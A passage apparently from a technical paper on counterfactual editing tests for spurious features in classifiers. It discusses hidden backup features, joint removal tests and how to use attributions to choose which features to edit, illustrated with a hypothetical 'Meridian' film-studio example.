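The developer has to name the features before testing them. Xing and colleagues could switch the view because their data recorded it, but their generator cannot selectively change an unlabelled scanner artefact. Likewise, two models that are mechanistically similar under one set of interventions may not be when more interventions are added.

Edited inputs may also differ from natural ones. BERT could distinguish original film reviews from edited ones with 77.3% accuracy, although the workers who edited them had instructions to keep each review coherent. A model that reacts to awkward phrasing might change its output for that reason alone. A developer testing "Meridian" can check for this with a control edit that replaces a neutral word just as clumsily, which should have little effect if the model isn't reacting to the phrasing.

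An edit may change more than one feature. When one version of the X-ray generator flipped the view, a separate classifier's diagnosis matched the original in only 73% of the images. The classifier's own errors explain some of the mismatches, but the generator may also have added or removed signs of fluid, in which case a model would be right to change its diagnosis.

Backup features are harder to detect. Suppose every Meridian review also names the same director. The original model adds 1 point for the studio and ignores the director, while the augmented model adds 1 point if either name appears. Removing "Meridian" lowers the original model's score by 1 and leaves the augmented model's score unchanged. The augmented model still relies on the studio, because it would add a point to a new review that names the studio and a different director. But the developer might conclude from the removal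 test that augmentation had ended that reliance.

To find such backups, the developer has to remove the features together as well as separately. Lubana and colleagues proved that a model invariant to each of two interventions is also invariant to both at once, but their proof assumes that the factors vary independently. Here the two names always occur together, so joint tests are still needed. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the developer will usually have to concentrate on strongly correlated features. The removal test for language models can also miss backups. Zhou and colleagues note that a suggestion can reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway, so a "non-influential" result doesn't rule out internal reliance.

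### Using attributions to choose the edits

Testing every word in a vocabulary, let alone every pair, is rarely practical. Attributions can narrow down which features to test, even if they are too unreliable to establish whether a model relies on them. *ModelDiff* uses training-data attribution this way, and feature attributions can be used similarly. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* uses attribution to look for the smallest image regions whose alteration changes a classifier's decision, so its search already includes an intervention.

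A developer could compute attributions for both models and list the features that rank highly in either one, along with those whose scores changed most. The next step is to edit each listed feature $j$ in held-out inputs and compare the responses. With $x_{j}'$ for the edited version of $x$, and $f_O$ and $f_A$ for the original and augmented models, the change in response is

$$\Delta_j(x) = \big[f_A(x_{j}') - f_A(x)\big] - \big[f_O(x_{j}') - f_O(x)\big] .$$

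For the spider web, the average of this quantity was about 10 percentage points. Positive and negative values can cancel in the average, so the developer should also look at the average absolute value. As with attributions, comparing retrained copies of the original model shows how large a difference to expect by chance.

An experiment in the follow-up by Kaushik and colleagues illustrates why the edits are necessary. They replaced chosen words in the training reviews with random ones and trained new classifiers. When they replaced the words that human editors had marked, a support vector machine's accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp business reviews. When they replaced all the other words instead, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 points on Yelp. They expected this pattern if the marked words determine sentiment and many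 of the others are spurious. The pattern did not appear when they used attention or gradients to choose the words.

This shows that a developer can't tell from a high score alone whether a feature is genuine or spurious. It doesn't prove that those attributions were unfaithful, because a faithful attribution should highlight "horror" if the classifier relies on it.

The list will also omit any feature that the attribution method misses in both models. The developer should therefore test a random sample of features whose attributions were low or did not change. If none of 20 such features shows a change in response, the response could still have changed for up to 14% of the features left off the list, at 95% confidence. If several show a change, the attributions are a poor guide to where augmentation changed the model, and the developer needs to choose features to edit another way, such as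 by asking specialists which ones they suspect.
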